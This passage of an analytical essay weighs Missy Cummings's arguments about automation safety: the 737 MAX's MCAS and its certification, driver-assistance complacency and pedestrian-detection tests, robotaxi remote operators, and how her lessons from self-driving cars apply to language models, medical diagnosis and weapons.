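Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples. Cummings doubted they could ever collect enough, since each new sensor or condition requires more data. She also rejected a popular alternative, combining machine learning with hand-written rules, because neither works under great uncertainty. She concluded that AI should not run safety-critical systems without significant human oversight, though she accepted limited uses such as slow shuttles in protected areas.

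The examples show that particular vision systems failed when conditions changed. They don't establish her broader claim that machine learning "fundamentally" lacks top-down reasoning. Models trained on both images and text can now identify a half-hidden stop sign from its surroundings, so that claim is no longer true as she stated it. Her practical concern still holds, because a system that often makes such inferences may still not make them reliably enough to drive a car.

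### What MCAS can show about machine learning

MCAS did not use machine learning; it compared a number with a threshold and moved the stabilizer. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, a paper on combining human and computer forecasts, mistakenly calls it "the AI." Cummings does not, but she uses the MAX in an argument about AI, so it matters which parts of the case apply to AI.

MCAS was brittle by Cummings's broad definition, because its rule worked only when the sensor did. Fixed rules could correct this without top-down reasoning. A simple comparison would have caught the disagreement of about 70 degrees between the left and right sensors on the Ethiopian aircraft. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors, does not repeat the command after the pilot trims against it, and leaves the pilot enough control to raise the nose. Barnett preferred the usual Airbus arrangement of three sensors with a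 majority vote, because with only two, a faulty sensor that reads normal could keep MCAS from acting when it should.

An engineer could have predicted the effect of a stuck sensor by reading the MCAS logic, but nobody can read a trained neural network that way. Cummings (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*. She writes that most established methods for testing software assume algorithms that perform the same way every time, whereas AI that reasons by probability can fail in unexpected ways. Repeatability doesn't fully capture the difference, because a fixed image classifier also gives the same answer to the same image every time, and the harder problem is predicting its answer to an image it has never seen.

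The MAX is thus good evidence about the organizations that build and approve software, though not about how learned systems perceive or generalize. Boeing trusted a new component too much because the rest of the aircraft was familiar, and it relied on pilots as the backup without preparing them. Both errors are possible with any kind of software, but they would probably be harder to catch in a learned system, which has no short list of rules for a reviewer to check.

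### Certification as the standard

Cummings was recommending aviation's approval process to the car industry well before the 737 MAX crashes. In 2016, she told the Senate that the FAA had "clear certification processes for aircraft software" and would never allow automatic landings without test evidence that it had approved. She contrasted this with Google's claim that its cars had driven 2 million miles without an accident, a distance that New York taxis cover in a day and a half. She said self-driving cars should not be certified until manufacturers disclosed how they tested them and released the data for outside experts to check. In April 2018, six months before the Lion Air crash, Duke Today (2018) reported her view that NHTSA sets rules later in a technology's development than the FAA does.

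The MAX then passed the certification process that Cummings had praised. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were defective.

Its investigators found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, a designation that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA did much of the checking. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not report them to the FAA. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

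The NTSB criticized the method as well as the people, writing in a letter to the FAA that the agency's guidance on how pilots respond to flight-control failures was inadequate. Inadequate guidance would have been a weakness even if the reviewers had been wholly independent. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA convened from US agencies and foreign regulators, made recommendations on certification and what happens afterward.

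Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA still delegates work to company employees, but the Act gives the agency a say over which of them may act for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, cites both the Act and the House report.

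Commentators in 2019 disagreed about what the crashes meant for cars. Quartz reported that experts had seen air travel as the "gold standard for autonomous safety" and concluded that the analogy had weakened. Sightline Institute (2019) took the crashes as proof that private companies may lack the incentive to put safety first, and therefore need stronger public regulation. Sightline has the better argument, since the worst failures came where the FAA relied on Boeing instead of checking for itself. But a regulator needs staff who can do the checking. *Self-Driving Cars Could Become an Unexpected Victim* (Beene, 2019) reports that Representative David Price, who chaired the House panel on transportation spending, doubted that the Transportation Department had enough of them. Cummings had raised the same doubt about the government in 2016.

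She has not directly answered the objection in her main writing since then. In her 2021 paper, she criticizes the software on the MAX and calls for protocols for certifying AI, but she does not discuss the FAA's approval of the MAX's software. Her 2023 paper and her 2026 interview with Physics Today do not mention the aircraft.

In her 2016 testimony, Cummings called for companies to publish their test data in addition to getting official approval. If such a rule had applied to Boeing, outside experts could have seen the test pilot's 10-second response before the MAX carried passengers.

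It would not solve the problem for learned software, because aviation itself has not worked out how to certify such software for its most critical functions. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional aircraft assurance only for selected uses, such as recognizing runway signs, and only up to the middle of the five levels of criticality. A car's vision system has to detect pedestrians, and missing one can kill. If regulators held that system to the aircraft standard today, they would have no settled procedure for certifying it.

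## Applying the lessons to cars and generative AI

Cummings thinks driver assistance, in which a car steers or controls its speed while a human driver remains responsible, has brought mode confusion to the road. In her 2021 interview with McKinsey Global Institute, she called the problem "new learning for the automotive world." She said drivers take the names of two Tesla systems, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving," literally. Some climb into the back seat, and others briefly let go of the wheel to pick up a phone or a french fry.

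### Misread names and missed changes

Most of these drivers know which mode the car is in. Someone who climbs into the back seat knows that Autopilot is on, but overestimates what it can do. Cummings described this better to the Carnegie Council the same year, when she said that automation only has to be good enough for people to develop "inappropriate trust," and that boredom makes the problem worse. Jalopnik's *Automation Transformed How Pilots Fly Planes* gives the example of Joshua Brown, who died in 2016 in a Tesla running on Autopilot. The NTSB found that he had relied on it too much without understanding its limits, and that Tesla had not done enough to keep drivers alert.

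Mode confusion in the strict sense can happen in a car too. In *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (2022), Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang tested two car models on a North Carolina highway, and one model suspended its automatic steering twice in 120 runs. A driver who missed that change would be like the Eastern 401 crew, who did not notice that their autopilot had disengaged. A clearer display could help that driver, but it would do little for someone who knows the system is on and believes what its name implies.

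### Safety features and convenience features

Cummings told Physics Today that safety features such as blind-spot warnings and automatic braking are "must-haves" because they work in the background. She objects to convenience features, which steer and control speed for long stretches. In George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot* (2023), she named GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise as examples, and said no car with driver assistance should allow hands-free driving because it "promotes you into complacency."

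She also said her own analysis of NHTSA's crash data showed that people who crash in cars with convenience features are statistically more likely to be seriously injured or killed. This finding concerns the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Drivers use these features largely on highways, where any crash is likely to be worse. Cummings made this point herself in late 2024 on the podcast The Deep View, where she linked many of the deaths in Tesla crashes to highway speeds and called it "just a physics problem." Unless her analysis compared crashes at similar speeds, it is weak evidence about the features.

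Her two groups also overlap more than she suggests, because drivers come to rely on background features too. Jalopnik describes studies by David Kidd of the Highway Loss Data Institute, who found that people with backup cameras check their mirrors and look over their shoulders less often. In a deadlier example from aviation, an airline crew forgot to set the wing flaps before takeoff in 1988, the system that should have warned them was not working that day, and 14 people died. Still, drivers whose cars automate only emergency braking have to keep steering, which gives them a reason to watch the road that hands-free drivers lack.

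### The dummy on the test track

Cummings told Physics Today in 2026 that her team had driven cars toward an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour a couple of hundred times, and that one system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. She did not name the study, but her description fits a second experiment in the 2022 report, in which cars made 243 runs on a closed track.

Cummings and colleagues rented six 2021 cars, three each of two models they called A and B. Each car reached 40 miles per hour with cruise control and automatic steering on. When the car was 350 feet, or about six seconds, from a six-foot dummy in a shirt and jeans, an assistant began pulling the dummy across the road at walking pace. They timed this so that the car would narrowly miss the dummy even if it didn't brake. Half the runs had clear lane lines and half had broken ones, to test whether poor markings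 interfere with pedestrian detection.

The Model A cars gave no sign of detecting the dummy in any of their 120 runs, and neither warned the driver nor braked. The Model B cars showed a pedestrian icon in 122 of 123 runs and braked in 103. In three runs, all on clear lane lines, a Model B car sped up with the dummy ahead but didn't hit it. One of the Model B cars typically detected the dummy about 100 feet later than the other two. In 63 percent of Model B runs, the icon was the only alert, and a distracted driver could easily miss it. Broken lane lines made no apparent difference to braking.

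Model A narrowly missed the dummy and may have correctly predicted that it had no need to brake, so its lack of response doesn't prove that it failed to detect the dummy. If this is the test Cummings meant, the cars are also too old to support a claim about systems on sale in 2026. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) found that automatic braking avoided 60 percent of nighttime impacts, up from none in 2019, but that performance was inconsistent across models.

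The test also fits awkwardly with her advice, because the systems that did not respond in Model A, collision warning and automatic braking, are the kind of safety features she recommends. It therefore doesn't show that convenience features are worse than safety features. The danger lies in the combination of two failures. In eight of the highway runs, Model A let the driver go about four and a half minutes without a reminder to touch the wheel, and on the track it did not react to a person crossing the road.

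### How long attention lasts

In the Physics Today interview, Cummings also described a four-hour simulated drive in which people's brain activity dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes, even when they were doing the driving. She did not give the number of drivers or the size of the drop.

Duke University's *Boredom and Driverless Cars* describes a project in Cummings's former lab on functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain. The lab wanted to know whether the method could reliably detect boredom in people supervising drones and driverless cars. In *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task*, Boyer, Cummings and colleagues tried it on people doing a simulated missile-defense job with long dull stretches. When the work suddenly picked up, the least engaged people showed a weaker blood-flow response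 and performed worse. The study links the brain signal to performance, but it did not test driving.

The drop in the four-hour study also appeared in manual driving, so it shows that long drives dull attention but not that automation dulls it further. *This is your brain on autopilot*, an on-road study on two interstates, compared manual and partly automated driving and found no detectable difference in two brain rhythms associated with workload and engagement. But its drivers were new to the technology and drove for 20 minutes at a time, which is about when the drop began in Cummings's study.

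Simulators have the opposite weakness. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* reported changes within ten-minute simulated drives, but cautioned that the changes might take longer to appear in a real car. Neither study tested the driver who matters most for Cummings's argument, one who has used the system for months and is an hour into a familiar trip.

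### Pilots and drivers

Cummings told the Carnegie Council that bored pilots are at least highly trained and have someone else in the cockpit, while bored drivers have a cellphone next to them. Jalopnik adds that a pilot may have up to a few minutes to troubleshoot a failure, but a driver would be lucky to have three seconds. Even an attentive person needs half a second to react, and a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 50 feet in that time.

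These differences mostly strengthen her warning. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher, put 18 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and regularly asked what they were thinking about. Their minds often wandered when they were supposed to be monitoring the automation. If trained pilots' minds wander, untrained drivers' minds probably will too. People paid to monitor self-driving cars have the same trouble. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supervising it was looking away. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman who also worked as a consultant to help Uber resume its road tests, points out in *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (2021) that nobody can watch the road every instant, if only because drivers also have to read signs.

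Cummings sometimes overstates the time pressure on drivers. She told McKinsey Global Institute that really bad things can happen in a tenth of a second in dense traffic, but nobody can react that fast, with or without automation. Her better examples are the Teslas on Autopilot that ran into fire trucks and police cars, since an attentive driver would often see a parked fire truck well in advance.

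The analogy between aircraft and cars is weaker for human failures. The Air France 447 crew had more than four minutes to respond but never understood what was wrong. A driver who looks up and sees a fire truck understands the danger immediately, when it is too late to react. Better information about the aircraft might have saved the Air France crew, whereas the driver needs something that keeps their eyes on the road.

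A car can also slow down and stop, which an aircraft cannot do in flight. Cummings therefore wants cars to act as guardians that notice when a driver has fallen asleep or is texting, then pull over and flash their lights.

Training is the hardest remedy to carry over from aviation to cars. Casner and Edwin Hutchins, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, give much of the credit for aviation's low crash rates since the 1990s to work on human factors, and Casner told Jalopnik that training helped most. Airlines can require their pilots to train, but car buyers usually get a short introduction at the dealership.

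### Cars with no driver

Hart thought aviation's long history of trouble between pilots and automation had "limited applicability" to driverless cars, because they have no driver to experience mode confusion. He thought a different lesson did apply: automation rarely causes accidents by breaking down, and more often runs into trouble in situations its designers did not foresee.

Hart's example is the 2009 landing on the Hudson, which Cummings uses to show people and computers working well together. Hart writes that a feature meant to damp an unwanted oscillation kept the pilots from raising the nose as far as they wanted. The aircraft hit the water harder than they expected, and the damage let water in. Both accounts can be true, since the same system could have helped the pilots during the glide and hindered them at the end.

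Cummings replies that self-driving cars still rely on humans, telling Physics Today that remote operators are "babysitting" every one on the road. She said that when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped and gridlocked the city because they were waiting for responses from their operators. Waymo describes these workers as advisers who respond to a car's requests for information while the car does the driving.

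The difference between advising and steering affects how far the lessons from aviation apply here. Cummings's evidence comes from military drones and is about steering. She told the Carnegie Council that the US Air Force let pilots in trailers take off and land drones 4,000 miles away, although the automation did it better. Network delays, added to the pilots' own half-second lag, made this dangerous. That is a good argument against driving a car by remote control, which she opposes on public roads.

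The power cut was a different kind of failure because many cars needed advice at once. Cummings's 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, describes a similar jam of 20 cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, that had lost contact with their operations center. When all its cars depend on remote staff, a whole fleet can stop at once and block ambulances, which is a wider disruption than an inattentive driver blocking one lane.

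Operators can also have too little control. In *Missy Cummings*, an early 2025 episode of the Center for Auto Safety's podcast, Cummings described a Waymo that kept circling an airport parking lot while the remote operator could not stop it. She argued that anyone supervising a robot should have a big red button to stop it. This is consistent with her objection to remote steering, which is dangerous because it requires quick, continuous reactions that an emergency stop does not.

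### The robotaxi forecast

In 2021 Cummings told McKinsey Global Institute that safe commercial robotaxis were not coming "anytime soon," except for some "very limited geo-fenced operations" (service inside a fixed area). By late 2024, according to The Deep View, Waymo was giving 150,000 rides a week in a few cities. Her main forecast was too pessimistic, but the exception fairly described Waymo's business. She credited the company with being "pretty safe up to this point" and wished it would carry passengers between every big city's airport and downtown.

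Cummings disagreed with Waymo about how safe its cars are. The podcast's host cited the company's figures for its first 22 million miles, which showed that, compared with human drivers, its cars had 84 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, 73 percent fewer with injuries and 48 percent fewer recorded by police. Cummings had analyzed the company's reports to the state of California and concluded that Waymo was at best on par with Uber and Lyft drivers, who by her count crash four to six times as often as the average driver, probably because their work keeps them looking at their phones.

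The two results are hard to compare. They cover different miles and measure Waymo against different drivers, and Waymo's figures leave out minor crashes.

Cummings also said that no fair comparison with human drivers was possible before about 250 million miles of commercial service. In her 2016 Senate testimony, she cited a similar figure, the RAND Corporation's estimate of 275 million miles without a death. American drivers have roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have about three deaths on average in 275 million miles, and the chance of having none would be about 5 percent.

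That threshold applies to deaths, which are rare. Airbag and injury crashes are much more common, so researchers can compare them after far fewer miles. Cummings also relied on common crashes when she ranked Waymo alongside Uber and Lyft. Both sides' figures date from 2024 and don't cover the larger service since then. By Cummings's account, a year later the service was big enough to gridlock San Francisco when it stopped.

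### Five lessons for other kinds of AI

In her IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings drew five lessons from self-driving cars and applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In her slides for a later talk, *Deploying AI*, she applied them to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker."

| Lesson | An example from the road |
|---|---|
| Human errors in coding replace human errors in operation | Faulty software sent a driverless car into a sign and a self-driving truck into a concrete barrier |
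| AI's failures are hard to predict | Cars brake hard for no obvious reason, known as phantom braking |
| Estimating probabilities is not the same as judgment under uncertainty | A Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn, and an oncoming car hit it |
| Maintaining AI matters as much as creating it | A Cruise car hit a long, articulated bus because its model expected a bus of normal length |
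| AI affects the whole system around it | Stopped robotaxis block streets and emergency vehicles |

The first lesson is the closest to her aviation cases. In the F-18 accident and on the 737 MAX, people outside the cockpit made the decisions that trapped the pilots. For cars, she uses the lesson to dispute the claim that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. NHTSA, the source of that number, had cautioned that a driver's error was the last event in a chain and not necessarily the cause of the crash.

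We can learn from this lesson where errors go, but not whether there are more or fewer of them. A software error can affect every car in a fleet, though one update can also fix them all. Cummings is wary of such updates. She told the Carnegie Council that companies should not be allowed to send out untested pedestrian-detection software and let the public do the testing.

"Coding" is also an imprecise word for language models, because nobody writes the line that produces a wrong answer. People instead choose the data, the training and the tests. The bus crash is an example of the same problem in a car. IEEE Spectrum reports that the lidar, a laser sensor, had correctly detected the bus, but the model rejected the reading.

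Cummings takes all her examples from the road, and none of the five lessons depends on an aircraft accident. She extends the lessons from cars to chatbots by arguing that both make statistical guesses from training data. The argument is reasonable for the second lesson, since nobody can list in advance how either kind of system will fail. It is weaker for the third. She wrote in 2023 that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information," but later evidence contradicts this.

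In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal Science. The system and general physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to cope with missing information by deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

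### Why a chatbot's answers vary

High average accuracy does not fully answer Cummings, whose main complaint in 2026 was unpredictability. She told Physics Today that a language model will answer the same question differently the second time, and that "neural nets are nondeterministic by design." Language models do often vary their answers this way, but she is wrong that the cause is nondeterminism built into neural nets.

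A trained neural network is a fixed set of numbers. Given the same text, it calculates the same probabilities for the next word, apart from tiny rounding differences. Its answers vary because the software then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. If the network gives "yes" 60 percent and "no" 40 percent, the software will answer "no" in about four runs out of ten. An engineer can set the software to always pick the most likely word, and it will then answer "yes" every time. Even with this setting, other answers can still vary occasionally, because servers process requests in changing groups. This causes rounding differences that can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

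Turning off the randomness would not make the answer right. If "no" is correct, the software would then be wrong every time. Model A's response to the dummy was consistent over 120 runs. Cummings makes a stronger form of her complaint in her IEEE Spectrum article, where she notes that a chatbot's reply can change when the user only reorders the words, and that a car may behave differently on the same road when the sun moves. These changes happen even in systems with no randomness, and engineers can't remove them with a setting.

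Besides a system's average score, a hospital would therefore need to know whether the system reaches the same diagnosis when a nurse words the symptoms differently, and whether a doctor would catch its mistakes.

### Weapons and reactors

Cummings most firmly opposes giving language models control of weapons. "There has never been a worse idea," she told Physics Today, and she was just as opposed to putting them inside nuclear reactors. She had already said on The Deep View that they should not do military planning or answer 911 calls, because they will always make some things up. People can't guarantee correct answers either, so whether to use a language model depends on how often errors happen, who can catch them and how much damage they do first, not just on whether errors are possible.

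Cummings accepts some uses of AI in weapons. In 2021 she told the Carnegie Council that it could be more ethical to let AI strike fixed targets such as buildings, for which there are plenty of images, than to leave them to a pilot under fire. She would also let AI stop a weapon from firing, for instance when it detects children near the target, because "not firing is a safe state." But she did not expect AI to be fit to choose moving targets in her lifetime.

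That argument is better than the one about randomness, and it applies directly to language models. A model that can fire a weapon may kill someone before anybody has checked its answer, whereas one that can only hold fire does limited harm when it is wrong.
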